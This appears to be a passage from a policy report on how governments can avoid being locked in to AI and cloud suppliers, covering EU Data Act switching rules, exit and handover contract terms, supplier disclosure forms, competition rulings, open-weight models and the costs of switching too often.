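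According to *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a supplier can still impose a proportionate penalty on a customer who ends a fixed-term contract early. It can also charge for moving data between two clouds that a customer uses simultaneously, so the Act does more for customers who leave than for those who want to keep two suppliers. To protect trade secrets, suppliers may also withhold data about how their service works internally, which probably includes the parameters of a commercial AI model.

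EU governments now want to amend the Data Act. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that on 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position on a package called the Digital Omnibus, which they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes an earlier draft that would exempt some contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching rules. The exemptions would cover contracts with smaller suppliers and contracts for services heavily adapted to one customer, as government systems often are. The ban on switching charges would still apply to these contracts.

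Fees are often a small part of the problem. If 1 million of the tax agency's 12 million switching cost is a fee, abolishing the fee still leaves 11 million, and the agency stays with its supplier. The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) points out that a regulation cannot untangle data that a customer has built into one company's services over several years. But if the agency had also kept its records in a common format, saving 3 million in conversion, switching would cost 8 million and be worthwhile.

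### Contract terms, their costs and how they fail

A *break clause* lets the customer leave before the contract ends. Suppose a supplier spends 6 million on installation and expects to recover 1 million a year over six years. If the customer can leave after three, the supplier will want 2 million a year for those three years, or a leaving payment of 3 million. The clause fails if nobody has prepared a replacement, as happened with the NHS platform. The break date may also come at a bad time, since a minister who takes office three months before it has little time to use the clause. A right to leave at any time with six months' notice suits countries where elections are hard to predict.

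*Handover* terms oblige the supplier to return data and documentation. Garland warns that an agency can own its data and still lose what it has built with that data. A fine-tuned model (a general model trained further on the agency's material) usually runs only on the original company's platform. An OMB memorandum of December 2025 also tells agencies to avoid forcing suppliers to disclose model parameters, according to Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*.

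An agency that adapts an open-weight model can run it on any suitable computer, so Garland goes too far when he says that no fine-tuned system can move between suppliers. If the agency adapts a closed model, it can keep its training examples, instructions and test cases and use them to adapt a rival's model. Storing these is cheap, but someone has to keep them up to date, and a busy office will be tempted to skip the work.

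*Exit plans* are worth little until someone has tested them. Since January 2025, the EU has required banks to test their plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. M-25-22, the US memo on federal AI procurement, contains no similar requirement for agencies. A benefits ministry with 50 offices could run one of them on a rival system for two weeks a year, paying for a second licence and some overtime. The results will be misleading if the office handles only easy cases or if the current supplier's engineers do the difficult parts.

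*Two suppliers for one function* let the customer credibly threaten to switch. Suppose the tax agency spends 10 million a year on AI and a second supplier adds 15 per cent, or 1.5 million. If this cuts the cost of switching from 12 million to 4 million, the most the main supplier can overcharge falls from 2.4 million a year to 0.8 million. The agency saves up to 1.6 million a year, so on price alone the arrangement barely pays for itself. The arrangement fails if both products rely on the same model or cloud. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 disrupted services at banks and at Britain's tax authority on the same day.

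*Staff who can run the system* make the other terms usable. Ten engineers at 150,000 each would cost 1.5 million a year, three-quarters of what the tax agency would save by moving to the cheaper rival. Several agencies could share the engineers, but private companies may hire them away and a new government may dismiss them.

AI may reduce the number of engineers a government needs. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) argues that AI agents are taking over more of the work of writing and changing software, so control over the means of producing software matters more. A ministry might use one company's coding agents to leave another company's platform, then find that nobody can maintain the new system without those agents.

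### Do suppliers' answers inform buyers?

Buyers also need to know whether a rival's product works well. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies that began with state and local governments, publishes a standard form with 23 open-ended questions for AI suppliers. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

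Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One supplier said only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same test.

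Suppliers had reasons to be vague on the forms. The coalition publishes many of them, and some suppliers saw them as advertising. One feared that competitors could use public-records requests to obtain anything it wrote. Others had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. A buyer who wants two independent suppliers may therefore choose two that resell the same model.

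Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation but cannot replace testing or an independent audit. They volunteered in the coalition's meetings, which gave them insight but also a stake in its work. They studied completed forms from a small share of the hundreds of suppliers that use it, and did not score what suppliers disclosed about the cost of leaving. Before signing, a buyer could ask for that cost separately, with a price for each stage of the handover.

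### Competition law

Competition authorities can act against a supplier that no single customer could challenge, but their decisions on AI and cloud companies have done little to make switching easier for governments.

In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over the company but did not control it. That July, the authority's cloud inquiry concluded that competition was not working well. It ordered no changes but recommended that the authority consider using newer powers over Amazon and Microsoft.

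In December 2024, the European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips, without conditions. Its most useful decision for public bodies came in September 2025, when it legally bound Microsoft to its promises to sell its office software without the Teams messaging service at a lower price and to let customers move their Teams data to a rival. A ministry can therefore replace Teams and keep the rest of the package.

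After finding that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, US judge Amit Mehta barred it in September 2025 from signing exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. He also ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google has appealed. The ruling helps rival AI companies reach consumers, but it does not help a ministry move its records to another supplier.

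Antitrust cases are slow, but they can survive a change of government. The European Commission reached its decision on Microsoft Teams more than five years after a competitor complained in July 2020, long enough for a government to serve a full four-year term. The US Justice Department sued Google in the last months of Trump's first term, won under Biden and obtained the remedy in Trump's second term.

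### Public and open-weight models

A government can also keep a model that no company can withdraw. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone may download and adapt. They published its parameters, training code and documentation of its training data. Apertus was weaker than the best commercial models of the time, but many government tasks, such as sorting letters or summarising a file, do not need the best model.

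Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single server with several AI chips. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter version can run on one good graphics card. A ministry with a modest budget could therefore afford the equipment, though it would still need someone to maintain it.

Public ownership of the model does not remove dependence on hardware. The Swiss team trained its public model, Apertus, on thousands of Nvidia chips. If a ministry rents computers to run the model, the cloud company can cut it off. If the ministry owns the computers, a ban on chip sales would hurt it only gradually, as equipment wore out or demand grew. Parliament could stop funding a public model, but copies that other governments had already downloaded would keep working.

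Buying rules can also put open models at a disadvantage. Will reports that GSA's clause exempts fully open models, whose code and training data are public along with their parameters, from its rules on foreign control. Open-weight models, for which only the parameters are public, get no exemption. This may be a reasonable security precaution, since parameters alone do not show how a model was trained, but it leaves agencies with fewer cheap fallbacks.

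### Options for states with few specialists

A country that changes its government every two years and employs only a few AI experts cannot do all of this. Some of the measures below would be harder for it to carry out than others.

| Measure | Specialists needed | Can one short-lived government complete it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard exit clauses | Few | Yes, at the next contract | Somebody has to enforce them |
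| Records in a common format | Few | Yes, for new records | Tools built on the old platform do not move |
| Joint purchasing | Few in each country | Only if partners are ready | Every member may choose the same supplier |
| Regional technical body | Shared among members | No | Each new government has to keep paying |
| Tested exit plan | Several | Yes, but the next one has to repeat it | Easy to cut from a budget |

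Standard contract clauses are the easiest place to start. The EU's Data Act already sets terms that large suppliers must offer European customers, so a country outside the EU can ask for those terms instead of drafting its own. A supplier that refuses can't credibly claim that they are impractical.

Joint purchasing spreads the cost of expertise. If preparing a good contract costs 300,000, a country buying 2 million worth of AI spends the equivalent of 15 per cent of the purchase on preparation. Ten such countries sharing the work would spend 1.5 per cent each. They should approve several suppliers, because a joint contract with one company would secure a low price but leave none of them with experience of a rival. Sharing prices helps even when governments buy separately. Since March 2026, the US Office of Management and Budget has told federal agencies to collect suppliers' prices and share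 them across the government, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Issues New Policy On Federal IT Transparency And Acquisition Oversight* (2026).

Regional bodies can keep knowledge that a single ministry would lose at the next election. Estonia and Finland set up a joint institute in 2017 to maintain X-Road, the open-source software through which their government databases exchange information, and Iceland later joined. These are rich countries with strong institutions, so the institute is a useful example of how to organise such a body but weaker evidence that one would work elsewhere.

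Ukraine is closer to the societies in question. Volunteers and officials developed an open-source procurement system called ProZorro after the 2014 revolution, and public bodies had to use it from 2016. Anyone can see the bids and contracts. ProZorro survived the landslide defeat of the president and governing parties in 2019, although wartime rules later let buyers bypass it for a time. Losing bidders can see what happened and have a reason to complain, but publication does not stop a minister from favouring a friend.

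### When every government brings its own supplier

If governments can change suppliers easily, they may do it too often. Munich's council decided in 2003 to replace Microsoft Windows with the open-source system Linux, and had moved about 15,000 computers by 2013. A new coalition took over in 2014, and in 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at an estimated cost of €50 million. After the 2020 election, another coalition promised to prefer open-source software again. Each decision had arguments in its favour, but the city paid for two large migrations in less than two decades.

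A government may also switch suppliers to reward its friends or punish its critics. In 2019 the US Department of Defense awarded Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump had pressed officials to deny it the work because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owned the *Washington Post*. The department cancelled the contract in 2021, before any court had ruled on that claim, and later divided the work among four companies, including Amazon and Microsoft.

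Newer American contract terms leave more room for such disputes. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes an OMB memorandum that lets agencies terminate a supplier's contract if it refuses to correct breaches of "ideological neutrality". GSA's clause lets the government test models for bias and for "other factors determined by the Government". An administration or its successor could probably use such wording to justify removing a supplier for political reasons.

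Once the tax agency can afford to switch suppliers, its current supplier has to charge less, so the agency saves money even if it stays. Being easy to replace also gives suppliers less reason to buy political favours, as Milanovic and colleagues would expect, because the next minister can cancel the contract.

That restraint weakens if two parties alternate between two favoured companies. Each company earns good money while its party governs, then waits out the next term expecting to return, and taxpayers pay for every switch. To prevent this, a government's right to leave a supplier has to come with a duty to hold an open competition for the replacement and publish the reasons for its choice. A government could still rig the competition, but the company it had just dismissed would know the system well enough to expose a bad excuse.
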